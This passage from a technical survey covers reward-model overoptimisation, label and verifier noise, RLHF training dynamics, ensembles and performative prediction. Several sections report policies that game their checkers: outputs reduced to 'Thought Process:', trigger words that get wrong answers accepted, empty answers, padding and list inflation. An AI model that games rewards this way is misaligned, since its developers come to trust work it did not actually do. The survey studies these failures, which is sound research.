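True value still rises with t, so they call the effect benign, even though the correlation between true value and score among the selected candidates falls to zero. This rise depends on the condition on the variances. If Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and Cov(V, X) = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25t, so harder optimisation lowers true value.

In the second case, V is never negative, and X has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when V is small. Optimisation then drives V towards zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. If the density of the errors falls as 1/x^b, the average true value falls as 1/t^(b−1), so doubling the threshold t divides it by 4 when b = 3 and by 8 when b = 4. It is therefore hard to judge the danger from the weight of the tail without also knowing how the error depends on V.

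Dependence may also explain why gold scores eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' results, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that outputs with large errors probably also have features that lower their true value. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too. Even with heavy tails, independent noise could not have pushed the average gold score below its starting level, so a fall that far would be evidence of dependence.

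## How often are human labels and automatic checkers wrong, and what does that do to training?

Human comparisons and automatic checks usually give one of two verdicts. An error reverses the verdict, so the useful measure is how often errors happen.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of doubtful labels in five public datasets.

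| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The percentages come from Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding labelling errors. It compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. Some of the flagged labels may therefore be correct, because the model's prediction may be wrong.

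A flag can also mark a close call on which reasonable people disagree. In addition, Pan and colleagues treat each response separately instead of in pairs. If a dataset of comparisons is split this way, a poor response may be labeled good because it beat a worse one, and the program may flag it even though the comparison was correct.

The highest figure, 48% for SHP, is especially hard to interpret as an error rate. If that many two-way labels were wrong, the labels would be nearly as uninformative as coin tosses, and a model trained on them could hardly be used to identify the wrong ones. More plausibly, the labels in SHP are hard to predict from the text.

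Pan and colleagues use the estimates to decide how many labels to leave out when training a reward model, and they drop the ones that agree least with the labels of similar responses. This filtering suits random errors, but if a label is unusual because it records a minority view, it also removes that view from the training data.

### Slips, disagreement and answers without a preference

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of careless labelling. In the model, an annotator judges some comparisons carefully and guesses the rest. The careful judgements follow the population's preferences, so if 90% of people prefer answer A, a careful annotator picks A with 90% probability.

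In this model, carelessness and real disagreement can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose everybody prefers A but annotators guess on 20% of comparisons. Each annotator then picks A 90% of the time, and two annotators agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If instead all annotators are careful but 10% of them prefer B, two annotators also agree 82% of the time.

Asking the same person twice helps distinguish careless annotators from careful ones who disagree because their preferences differ. The careless annotators would repeat their answer only 82% of the time, while the careful ones would always repeat it if their preferences were stable. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators' self-consistency because a preference has no correct label to compare it with. Collecting more labels averages out guesses, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between people who want different things.

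Some people answer questions without having any preference, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, many people gave essentially unrelated answers to the same question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training data also contains non-attitudes, along with preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

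In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, people rated items from 0 to 100. PRISM had 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated similar items, and 19.9% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw the greeting "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms the share was 35.7%, but four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

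Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated identical exchanges inconsistently. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot, four to be mistakes in doing the task, and one to be a real but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the 57% doesn't apply to labels in general.

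In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as an effect of this filtering. These results don't show that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent.

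For a reward model, random labeling errors are the least harmful of these problems. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, a true preference probability P appears in the data as e + (1 − 2e)P. With e = 20%, an output that should win 88% of comparisons wins only 73%, and its score lead under the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 2 points to 1. These random errors leave the outputs in the same order, but a consistent bias in the labels can change the order because the reward model learns the bias as a preference.

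### How errors shrink the learning signal

The factor 1 − 2e is a special case of a formula for automatic checkers, or verifiers. A verifier compares an answer with a known one, runs a program against tests, or asks a language model for a verdict. Developers usually give an accepted answer a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. A verifier can make two kinds of error:

- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.
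- The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

A right answer earns 1 − (false-negative rate) on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. Training depends on the difference between these averages:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

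If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. Suppose a policy gets half its answers right. Right answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.1, and the overall average is 0.45. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, draws several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Right answers are then 0.35 above the average and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect verifier both distances would be 0.5, so the noisy signal is 70% as strong.

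GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the factor. It stays at about 0.7 when half the answers are right but falls to 0.47 when 90% are right, because the verifier's errors add variation to rewards that would otherwise nearly all be 1. Verifier noise therefore slows learning more on questions the policy usually gets right than on those it gets right half the time.

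### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO training should proceed if verifier errors are random. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

−η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

Every factor after the minus sign is positive except possibly J. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear, and noise only affects how long this takes. If J is zero, the policy has no systematic tendency to improve or get worse. If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they are the only ones left. The formula gives no change when p is 1, because training cannot reinforce a right answer that never occurs. With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles at an intermediate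 accuracy that depends on J.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly reversed the test results at chosen rates and repeated each setting five times, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
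|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training improved the model when J was positive, left it almost unchanged when J was zero, and ruined it when J was −0.1, the only negative value in the table. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still less accurate than the clean ones, so the results don't establish that noisy training eventually catches up.

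At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this in support of a result about late training, but that result implies that the verifier with only false positives should do better, and it did worse. The standard deviation, σ, explains the difference better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. This can't be the whole explanation, since J/σ is about 1.5 in the run with J = 0.7, which improved considerably more than the run with either of these verifiers.

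### How often real checkers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. Some of the error rates it collects can be used to calculate J.

| Verifier | Tested on | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
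| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". They accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. In an audit by Xin, widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, depending on which of four configurations was used. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

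Tests of computer programs more often accept wrong answers, because a few tests cannot cover every case. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejects. Researchers who inspected such programs found that only about half were wrong, so the thorough tests also had errors. Even a formal proof checker can mislead, because it establishes only that a proof matches a formal statement, and that statement may not express the intended problem.

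Language-model judges are usually too lenient, although a learned verifier can also be too strict, as the reward model in the table is. Combining judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli found that nine leading judges made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Why the training results seem to conflict

Some studies in the review conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others find that noise is destructive. Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of questions, for an average J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without noise. Zhu and Kang instead replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the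 references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by distinguishing two kinds of error. Random reversals push in different directions on different questions, so much of their effect cancels out. When wrong reference answers come from a model's own mistakes, training keeps rewarding mistakes the model already tends to make.

Training settings explain some other differences. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty but without clipping, the usual limit on how far a single update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

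Other results fit J less well. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means J = 0.62. The judges' errors were probably not random.

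The opposite anomaly is improvement without any useful signal. Purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under the same treatment. Researchers disagree about the cause:

- Clipping may strengthen habits that already served the Qwen model well, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
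- The model may have seen the test during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, while a Llama model managed 3.8%.
- Stronger models may benefit from such training regardless of family, since some models other than Qwen gained as well.

This is a problem for the whole field, because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Experiments with Qwen models on old benchmarks may make verifier noise look less harmful than it is.

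### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier is wrong, they can adjust the rewards to account for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces a reward r with (r − false-positive rate)/J, where J is 1 minus the false-positive and false-negative rates. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect verifier. However, dividing by J also magnifies random fluctuations, making them ten times larger at J = 0.1.

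The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight equal to that rate (0.2 here) and rejected answers a weight of that rate minus 1 (−0.8). Right answers then get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The difference between these averages is J, so the update goes in the right direction without any division.

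With this simple kind of noise, though, uncorrected rewards also push the model in the right direction on average, with J times the strength. A correction can still help by restoring the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty, or by changing how much the updates fluctuate. Cai and colleagues apply the corrections after GRPO's averaging and rescaling, which would otherwise cancel them.

A small language model can help estimate a rule-based checker's false-negative rate by rechecking a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections. Scaled to all 400 rejections, that suggests 60 false negatives among 660 correct answers, or about 9%.

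The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "second opinion" column, the language model's verdicts changed the rewards directly. In the last column, they were used to estimate the error rate for the forward correction.

| Model | Rule only | Language-model judge only | Rule with second opinion | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
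| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. Overturning rejections directly made three of the four models worse, perhaps because the second model also accepted wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was 20% for all formats, but the false-negative rate was 5% for some and 45% for others, so J was 0.75 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. Without correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although training should have improved it because J was positive. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The corrections can evidently work even when errors are not completely random,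 at least in some cases, but Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references, even with the true error rates.

### Errors that a policy can learn

J is an average over a policy's current answers. Using it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, so the policy would gain nothing by choosing one kind of wrong answer over another. If a particular phrase or format reliably gets answers accepted, the policy can learn to produce it.

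Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs use a trick that always gets a wrong answer accepted. The rest are honest attempts, 30% of them right, and the verifier judges those perfectly. It accepts only 1.4% of all wrong answers, so J is 0.99. But the trick earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the policy can learn to use the trick more easily than it can learn to be right. By the time the trick makes up 90% of outputs, accuracy has fallen to 3% and J to 0.07. J never falls below zero because the verifier never rejects a right answer, so a developer who checked only the sign of J would expect accuracy to rise.

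Egashira and colleagues built verifiers like this for arithmetic tasks. Training with a correct verifier reached 85.6% accuracy. With a verifier that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. With one that accepted wrong answers opening with "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the product of how often the policy initially used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

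The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody has deliberately weakened. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to accept outputs that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained ten policies against a judge on mathematics problems, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

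Some repeatable errors stay harmless because the policy finds no general way to use them. When Zhang trained a policy on the incomplete MBPP tests, the errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The errors also did not become more common over 800 steps, probably because each problem's tests miss different mistakes, so no single trick works on all of them. Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, one policy started answering in Chinese.

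Occasional access to a correct verifier helps only partly. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, accuracy that had levelled off recovered, but later than in clean training. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Resampling against imperfect tests

Verifier errors also limit methods that leave the policy unchanged. A developer can ask a model for programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that this cannot raise accuracy indefinitely unless the tests are perfect. If the model solves a problem with probability a on each attempt, the first program to pass is right with probability

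a(1 − false-negative rate) / [a(1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a)(false-positive rate)]

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, 77% of accepted programs are correct if the model is right 30% of the time, and 47% if it is right 10% of the time. No amount of resampling would let the weaker model match one that is right half the time on its first attempt. On a problem that the model can never solve, each attempt adds to the risk of accepting a wrong program, which reaches 65% after ten attempts.

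For resampling, the ratio between the share of right answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts matters more than the difference between them, J. Two verifiers in the experiments of Rad and colleagues had J = 0.3. One never accepted a wrong answer, so resampling with it would be perfectly accurate but slow. The other accepted 70% of wrong answers and would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 30% of the time to only 38%.

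Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, so a developer can require a higher score and accept fewer answers. Dorner and colleagues, whose analysis Gupta and Joshi summarise, show that the accuracy limit of resampling then depends on how the verifier performs when it accepts almost no wrong answers. Accuracy gains from the first few samples cannot predict that limit.

Tests written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, can accept faulty repairs or reject correct ones. Rajan used a program that repeatedly looked for faulty repairs that the existing tests would accept. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems, or 18.4% when it had only one attempt. These figures measure how many problems have a weakness that an attacker can find, and the share of ordinary faulty repairs that pass could be much lower. When language models wrote replacement tests,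 61.9% rejected the correct reference repair.

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in an audit released in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, therefore have faulty tests. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rates. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

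## What happens when the candidates, the world or the objective change?

Developers measure a proxy's error on one set of outputs, and the figure may not hold for another set. Suppose that a reward model scores answers to questions about tax, and that it was accurate when its developers tested it. Three kinds of change can make it inaccurate:

- The candidates change. The policy starts to write 500-word answers, although the reward model learned from answers of 50 to 200 words.
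- The world changes. The government raises a tax rate, and the reward model still prefers answers that give the old one.
- The objective changes. Users who once wanted a full explanation now want one line and a link.

The first change happens in every training run, because optimisation works by moving the policy. Researchers call it policy-induced distribution shift.

### How optimisation moves the policy away from the training data

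Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the problem. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They mention that policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The word-counting proxy from the discussion of small models shows how this happens. It scores an answer by dividing its word count by 200. This score is correct for answers of up to 200 words but too high for longer ones, because the true value falls beyond that length. Suppose the lengths of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 125 words and a standard deviation of 25.

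1. The developers collect comparisons from the starting policy. Only about one answer in 740 is longer than 200 words, so the proxy is almost always exact. Its average error is 0.00007.
2. They train the policy with a KL penalty of strength β. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which raises the average length by 25²/(200β) words and leaves the spread unchanged.
3. As β falls, more answers exceed 200 words, where the proxy extends a rule that no longer holds.

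| Penalty β | Average length (words) | Answers over 200 words | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 125 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 188 | 31% | 3.1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 281 | 99.9% | 19.5 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 438 | 100% | 78 | 2.19 | 0.41 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but its average error rises from 0.00007 to 1.78 because the answers have changed. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) also treats the shift as an exponential reweighting of the starting policy. It therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy instead of by the model's prediction error.

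Length can also mislead a reward model within the range of lengths it was trained on. If informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to use length as a proxy for information. The policy can then add words without adding information, and a padded answer of 150 words scores too high.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from legal reasoning, in which the proxy reward was built from surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, or 1.9 standard deviations, until they clustered at the output length limit. This proxy was crude, and a learned reward model would usually respond to more than surface features.

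In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a less visible problem with learned reward models. They pretrained five language models of each size that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary test comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

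Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries out of 16 more than half the time, even though the models had looked interchangeable. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 summaries could be equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen summaries significantly lower than the model that chose them did. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less, especially with a weak KL penalty.

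### What a low training error guarantees

The coverage bound introduced earlier limits the average error under the optimised policy to √(C·s²), where s² is the average squared error on the training distribution and C measures how far the policy has moved. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for reinforcement learning, on the condition that the policy produces no outputs that had zero probability under the distribution used to train the reward model. The training error places no limit on the error for such outputs.

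Even when the condition holds, the bound quickly becomes too loose to use as β falls. In the length example, where s is 0.0027, the bound is 0.06 at β = 0.05 and the actual average error is 0.04. At β = 0.02, the bound is about 800,000 and the actual average error is 0.61.

Huang and colleagues proved that a better selection method can't remove the problem entirely. Take any method that chooses outputs with the help of a reward model, any average squared error s², and any coverage C of at least 16 that the starting policy allows. There is then some true objective, and some reward model with an error no larger than s², for which the method falls short of a policy with coverage at most C by at least

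¼·√(C·s²)

With s = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.125. The theorem assumes that the method has no access to the true reward, and it describes the worst case for each method, so an ordinary reward model may do much better. A low training error guarantees good results only relative to policies that stay close enough to the starting one. How far a developer should let the policy move therefore depends on the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats this as a question of setting a KL budget.

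*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts on the outputs it was trained on and how well it predicts on the optimised policy's outputs. It advises developers to monitor the KL divergence, accuracy on held-out comparisons, calibration and examples with extreme rewards. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that held-out accuracy is the weakest of these checks unless the comparisons come from the current policy.

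Some reward models remain accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The paper checks these estimates against an answer key, using 25,600 answers per run from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy during training. The judge's calibration error, the average difference between its probabilities and the actual share of right answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model.

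The gap between the new judge's reward and the truth did not widen during training. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. This is good evidence that overoptimisation can be avoided in some settings. However, the evidence covers only questions with definite answers, and an average over 25,600 answers could miss a rare trick that would become common in a longer run.

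### Relabelling fresh outputs

As the policy changes, developers can also collect new comparisons of its outputs, retrain the reward model with them and optimise again, so that the reward model's training data includes outputs like the ones it must now score.

Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their fitted law for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), in which β is the coefficient for how quickly the gains decline. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each round gains (d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)). Adding the rounds gives

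R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the predicted benefit of relabelling is βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Relabelling leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not recover what the policy loses by selecting for noise.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. It can't hold for a large number of rounds, k. For a fixed total distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as k rises, because very short rounds stay near the start, where the fitted law is unrealistically steep. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some value of k but did not know which.

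In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

Relabelling helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances. Reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did best, partly because they had four times as much data by the end. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, so fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset.

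The starting point of each round made a large difference:

- Restarting from the original policy worked best. The distances then don't add up, which breaks the second assumption of the formula.
- Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, did worst. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.
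- Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but the results had not caught up with a full restart after four rounds.

This result does not refute the prediction, because each round ran long enough to overoptimise instead of covering a small part of the total distance. A fair test would stop each round early and relabel before starting the next. The experiment does show that if developers relabel too late, a better reward model may fail to repair the policy.

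The gains levelled off after about three rounds. The formula implies shrinking gains, but so would many other accounts of retraining. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every variant Wolf and colleagues tried. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but the distributions of the two scores still diverged when the policy changed a lot within a round. An average can therefore make a reward model look safer than it is for the highest-scoring outputs.

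### Ensembles

New labels cost money, so some developers try to guard against reward model errors with the labels they already have. They train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower the score of any output on which the models disagree.

Suppose five reward models score output A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score output B at 2.5. A has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, because one reward model gave it a 7. B ranks higher if outputs are compared by their lowest score, 2.5 to 2, or by the average minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

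In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

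Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that ensembles work better if the members come from different pretraining runs, which takes much more compute than repeating only the fine-tuning. With the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

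Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

- About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of their wording from the post.
- When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

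Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning near the training data, where chance differences in training lead to different scores. Far from the data, all the models may extend the same pattern. Five reward models that had learned to score long answers highly would all give a 600-word answer a high score. If all five score a list 3 points too high, their variance is zero and even the lowest score is 3 points too high.

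The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Coste and colleagues treated the gold reward model as correct by definition, so any bias towards lists that it shared with the proxies would not have counted as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their proxies on human comparisons, read the outputs and used two evaluators. The evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the proxies showed less overoptimisation than the other, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on them.

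Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds into ensembles. With 70-million-parameter models, the ensembles did not clearly improve on the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, they came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons, so the value of an ensemble seems to depend on how good its individual models are.

### Pessimistic sampling

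Huang and colleagues keep the reward model unchanged and adjust how strongly its scores affect the choice of output. With best-of-n, the developer can adjust only n, and raising it makes the candidates more likely to include a good output but also more likely to include an overrated one.

Their method multiplies the starting probability of each output by (U − m)/b, or by zero if that value is negative. The developer sets b, and the method chooses m so that the multipliers average 1. It first draws a batch of outputs to estimate m. It then draws a second batch, accepts each output with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

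The multiplier rises linearly with the score, whereas with a KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the earlier example, one of the 10,000 candidates is worthless but has a score of 10. With b = 0.1, m is about 0.55. The best ordinary candidate becomes 4.5 times as likely as before and the bad one 94 times as likely, which still gives the bad one a probability of only 0.9%. The average true value is 0.84, and drawing more outputs does not lower it.

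With a KL penalty tuned to give about the same quality among the ordinary candidates (β = 0.15), the bad candidate's multiplier would be so large that the policy would select it almost every time.

If the developer sets b well, the worst-case loss from pessimistic sampling is proportional to √(C·s²), which matches the theoretical limit. The worst-case loss from best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to s^(2/3), even with the best choice of n. Cutting the error s to an eighth would reduce the worst-case loss to an eighth with pessimistic sampling, but only to a quarter with best-of-n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy with pessimistic sampling did not fall.

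The best value of b depends on s and C. Developers rarely know these values, but they can tune b by experiment. The method also protects mainly against overrated outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. If the reward model overrates a style that already appears in a third of outputs, tripling the probability of those outputs is enough to make every answer use that style.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

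The tax rate in the opening example would have changed regardless of the reward model. Developers can handle such changes by retraining on recent data, if new labels arrive before the facts change again. Keeping up is harder when people act on the proxy's predictions.

Predictions can change the outcomes they are meant to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app, whose forecast of the fastest route can become wrong when many drivers follow it and cause congestion. Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem and gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In this framework, using a model θ produces a distribution of data D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution.

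A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces:

θ_stable minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ_stable)

Retraining on those data would return the same model. Suppose a shortcut took 20 minutes before the app existed, and the average journey takes 45 − 0.5θ minutes when the app predicts θ. A low prediction attracts drivers and slows traffic. The app first predicts 20 minutes, and the journey takes 35. After retraining it predicts 35, which deters drivers, and the journey takes 27.5. The next predictions are 27.5, 31.3 and 29.4, and they settle at 30, where the prediction equals the journey time.

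Retraining works here because each error is half as large as the last. If drivers responded more strongly, so that the journey took 75 − 1.5θ minutes, the stable prediction would still be 30, but retraining would give 20, 45, 7.5 and 63.8, moving further from 30 each time. *Performative Prediction* proves that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge.

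A stable prediction can be accurate without benefiting anyone. At the stable point, the app correctly predicts a 30-minute journey, but drivers who previously used the shortcut now take ten minutes longer. A stable prediction also does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk, because another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

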